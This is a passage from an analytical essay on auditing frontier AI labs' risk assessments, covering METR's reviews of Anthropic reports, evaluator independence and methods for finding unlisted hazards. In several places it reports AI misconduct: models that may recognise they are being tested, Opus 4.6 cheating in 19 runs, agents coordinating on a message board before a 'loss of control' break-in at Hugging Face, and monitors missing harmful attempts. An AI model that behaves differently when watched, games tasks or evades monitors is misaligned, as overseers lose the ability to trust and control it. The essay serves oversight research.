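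METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to this among the published examples. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

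Five of the sixteen participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also saw the survey form, which began with a notice to staff that their answers would help decide whether to rule the capability out.

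METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic's rating was poorly supported, but nothing showed that it was too low, so the hazard doesn't count as underscored. Such weak support matters more for the next model, because a developer can't cite months of public use before a release, or at any time for a model it keeps for internal work.

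The varnish plant could estimate its rate of fires from its maintenance log. AI developers have almost no comparable record for catastrophes, and a clean record in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a thousand test runs pass without an escape, the true rate could still be about 0.3% per run, which would mean about 3,000 escapes in a million runs. At that rate, a thousand runs would all pass without an escape about one time in twenty.

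Experts have to fill the gap with judgement, and they disagree. Suppose two of them estimate how often a model will do something harmful without anyone catching it. Both think it tries in 1 of 100 runs, but one thinks the monitors miss 1 attempt in 100 and the other thinks they miss half. Their estimates are then 1 in 10,000 runs and 1 in 200. The ordinary average of these is about 1 in 400, and the average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,400, so the rating would depend on which average was used.

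Because the experts wrote down their assumptions, an auditor can see that they disagree only about the monitors. Someone can then plant a few hundred harmful actions and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors miss one in ten, both experts should move their estimates to about 1 in 1,000.

Some disagreements have no such test. The auditor should then report both figures and check whether the choice between them would change what the developer has to do. If the company's limit is 1 in 100,000, even the optimist's figure is too high, so the disagreement doesn't need to be settled. This check only works if the company has set a limit. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many of the thresholds they read used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurement. Ireland's health service had the same gap before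 its ransomware attack.

Rescoring also fails when the test results are misleading. METR's main disagreement with the sabotage report was that Claude Opus 4.6 may recognise when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Some of METR's own results supported this concern. While measuring how long a task the model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it hadn't used identical checks on both. A second team that only recalculates the developer's results has the same problem, so it also has to run some tests of its own.

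### Looking for hazards that nobody listed

If a register omits a hazard, the auditor has no claim about it to verify. The simplest way to find omissions is to compare the register with another list of risks. The EU's code of practice lists four risks, and Brundage and colleagues list four broader categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that develop between people and AI, such as emotional dependence. They judge that leading developers' policies fully include only information security.

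Brundage and colleagues also compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Every entry fitted a category, except those that didn't involve the most capable kind of AI or didn't do very significant harm. That is reassuring, but categories this broad can still hide gaps. For example, "unintended system behavior" covers what happened at Hugging Face, but nobody investigating that category would have started with a service that supplies software packages.

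Incident reports are more specific. For each incident and near miss, the auditor finds the cause and checks whether the register had an entry that would have led someone to it beforehand. There may be many incidents to check. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that figure yet. An auditor could work through a list of that length in a few weeks. This method only finds hazards that have already caused an incident or near miss.

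To detect the other failures, the auditor has to ask the staff. For example, OpenAI's on-call workers knew about the agents' message board before the leaders handling the response did, and an auditor could have learned more from a private conversation with one of them than from any document.

Interviews depend on people feeling safe to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make interviews less useful, whoever is right about the dismissals.

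The auditor can also estimate how many hazards are still missing by having two teams list hazards separately. Suppose the first team lists 40 and the second lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If its 30 hazards are also half of all hazards, the total is 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of shared hazards, here 40 × 30 / 20. Together the teams named 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are on neither list.

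The calculation assumes that the two teams find hazards independently. In practice, both will notice the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If there were 20 more hazards that neither team could have imagined, the lists would be the same, but the true total would be 80 and the number missing 30. The auditor should treat 10 as the minimum number missing and pick teams with different training, perhaps one of security engineers and one of people who study how models behave. The teams also need to agree beforehand on what counts as one hazard, or the overlap will depend on wording.

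Outsiders can go further and write their own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a few months before the events at Hugging Face. Starting from a danger instead of a company's claims makes it easier to notice something that all four have left out. But METR deliberately made it hard to compare the companies, as the Redwood Research author Buck points out on the forum LessWrong. Readers may therefore find out about a weakness without knowing which company has to fix it.

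### How far each kind of audit can reach

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. In the last column below, we apply the three failure types, which they don't use, to what they think each level can detect. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Types within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
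| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Testing through an interface, and a few internal documents | Glaring cases of unmitigated and underscored |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across departments, models without safeguards | Unmitigated and underscored, in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, all relevant staff, any process or decision | Both of these across the company, and some absent hazards |
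| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, several audit teams, short-notice inspections | The same, even if the company is hiding evidence |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at the first level and could reach the second by mid-2026. They thought auditors could reach the third in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

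The higher levels mostly add protection against deception. At AAL-2 the auditors assume that the company isn't actively misleading them, while at AAL-4 they could detect a fairly small training run that it had concealed. But even an honest company can leave a hazard out of its register, so an auditor at the highest level could confirm that every record was genuine and still overlook a danger that nobody had recorded. The two-team exercise, by contrast, would cost little and could be run before 2027.

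*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose instead of depth and names three functions. In **confirmation**, the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its argument from evidence to conclusion. Confirmation mainly finds underscored hazards. It is poor at finding absent ones because the assessor stays within the developer's framework. Reviewing a test's design also won't reveal a mistake made in running it.

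In **robustness** assessments, outsiders apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can expose unmitigated hazards and risk scores that hold up only under the developer's tests, and attackers who are free to choose their approach may also find hazards missing from the register. In **supplementation**, outsiders provide skills or staff the developer lacks. A biologist, for example, might add a hazard that programmers wouldn't have thought of. But the Forum says supplementation is less about judging safety claims, so a company that has had only this kind of help shouldn't present it as an audit.

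### What published reviews have found

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. METR (2025) examined the company's case that two earlier models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe. The two reviews from 2026 rate Anthropic's claims one by one, so their findings can be sorted by type. Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria into three groups that roughly match the three types and a fourth for governance.

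| What the reviewers examined | Absent | Underscored | Unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, February 2026 | One missing assumption | Significant gaps in reasoning for 8 of 15 claims | Monitoring covered 10% of Claude Code |
| Anthropic's case on automated research, February 2026 | One missing route to harm | Significant gaps in reasoning for 3 of 5 claims | None reported |
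| Frameworks of 12 companies, 2025 | Median score of 16% for identifying risks | Median of 17% for analysing risks | Median of 21% for treating risks |
| Monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Not part of the task | Not part of the task | New weaknesses at both |

For the underscored column, METR's two 2026 reviews show that Anthropic had justified its ratings badly, but not that it had underscored a hazard. METR agreed or mostly agreed with 18 of the 20 claims and was uncertain about the other two, one of which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. None of the gaps METR found in the justifications was serious enough to make it reject a report's main conclusion.

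Both absent items are gaps in an argument. The sabotage report considered whether a Claude model could sabotage research at another AI developer, but no longer stated that its reasoning depended on no other major developer using Claude at scale. In the other report, Anthropic argued only that its model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI development dangerously while people still chose the direction of the work. Careful reviewers can find gaps like these by reading the reports, but they are much less likely to find a shared package server that way.

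Anthropic revised the sabotage report within three weeks, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. That is fast compared with Equifax or Texas City, but the objections METR withdrew were about reasoning and evidence, and it is much easier to rewrite an argument than a monitoring system.

The overall framework grades are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved by adopting what other companies already do.

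Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written promises, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. A company's work could be more or less thorough than its documents suggest. Esso's management system would probably have scored well on such a test. The benchmark also comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

### Legal duties

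Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring an audit. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315, passed in 2026, makes large frontier developers hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks. Developers must also describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. A compliance audit can show that a promised safeguard doesn't exist, but the auditors have less reason to ask whether the framework left something out. Exxon's auditors had the same limitation at Longford.

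California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register where auditors of AI systems would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. The register would help buyers avoid disreputable auditors, but it wouldn't give good auditors access to anything.

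In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice must, under certain conditions, have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its experts can ask for access to the model and its source code, which no hired auditor can insist on, so they would be well placed to rescore a hazard. But access to a model would not necessarily reveal warnings like those before the Hugging Face break-in, which were in alerts and staff decisions.

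### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, went beyond any of these laws by pledging to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The White House accord later that month added a voluntary commitment to outside auditors.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start on more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio,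 a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training hasn't encouraged models to work secretly against the company and that no model has tried to do so in internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests, the only one of the four briefs directed towards absent hazards.

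In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The criticism seems fair, because if the company and the evaluator decide in advance what an assessment needs, the evaluator will have trouble following up on something neither expected.

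Neither company's arrangement reaches AAL-3, which requires auditors to have full access to every model, have authority to examine anything and be paid by someone other than the company. Both arrangements look closest to AAL-2, though their auditors have a better chance than most AAL-2 auditors of noticing something by accident.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to get any information they request unless the company gives a reason for refusing, and to be able to take serious concerns to the board. Their proposal starts with monitoring, the permissions of internal agents, and model alignment. Assessing the first two mostly means looking for unmitigated hazards, which is a sensible place to begin because short visits have already produced results there.

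### Independence, confidentiality and speed

Developers usually choose their own auditors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that many early "external" audits were hybrids, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block bad results. Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews. Anthropic didn't use that right, but readers can't tell from published reviews alone whether a company has suppressed others.

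Financial ties between evaluators and developers complicate this further. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays and which already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should do this work.

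Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and eventually paying auditors from sources other than the developer. These measures would reduce financial conflicts of interest, but an unpaid evaluator would still need the company to invite it back. Buck finds that dependence concerning, though he says his own organization could survive losing its official relationships with developers. A legal right of access would address the problem better than any contract. Auditors who aren't independent can still find serious problems, as Equifax's internal auditors did.

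Companies object that evaluators may leak trade secrets or find legally damaging material. Charnock and colleagues reply that banks, nuclear plants and meat processors already accept inspectors on site. A developer can keep evaluators on its own premises, limit what they take away and separate them from unrelated work. METR's review of the sabotage report also suggests that a review can be useful even when some material is kept secret. Anthropic had removed five passages. METR, which read the full text, thought it was reasonable to remove all of them and said the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions.

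The public still has to take METR's word for that. Buck distinguishes assessors who publish the facts behind a conclusion from those who publish only a verdict based on private facts. Readers can judge the second kind of verdict only by the assessor's reputation. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. This is useful when an assessor relies on interviews to find hazards missing from the register, but less useful than being able to publish the hazard.

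An assessor also has to decide how to score a company's refusal to disclose information. Assuming the worst encourages companies to disclose more, but it can make the assessment look foolish to people who know the facts. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers, once marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and Buck reports that some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. Publishing two scores, one based on what the company has shown and one on the assessor's best guess, would avoid most of this problem.

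The last objection is that models change faster than auditors can report on them. METR began its review of the automated research section on 6 March 2026 and published it nine weeks later, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic's own reports have a similar lag. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches.

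Brundage and colleagues say that how often something needs checking depends on what it is. An auditor can review governance once a year, monitor software settings automatically, and reopen the assessment after a major release or incident. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when those conditions change.

Continuous auditing is expensive, takes up the time of engineers who would otherwise be fixing faults, and needs scarce people and tools. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site, couldn't question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But only two weeks passed between the alert about the agents' message board and the break-in, and an evaluator who reported every quarter could easily have missed those two weeks. An evaluator already working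 at OpenAI who saw the alert and could take it to the company's board would have had time to ask for the tests to stop.
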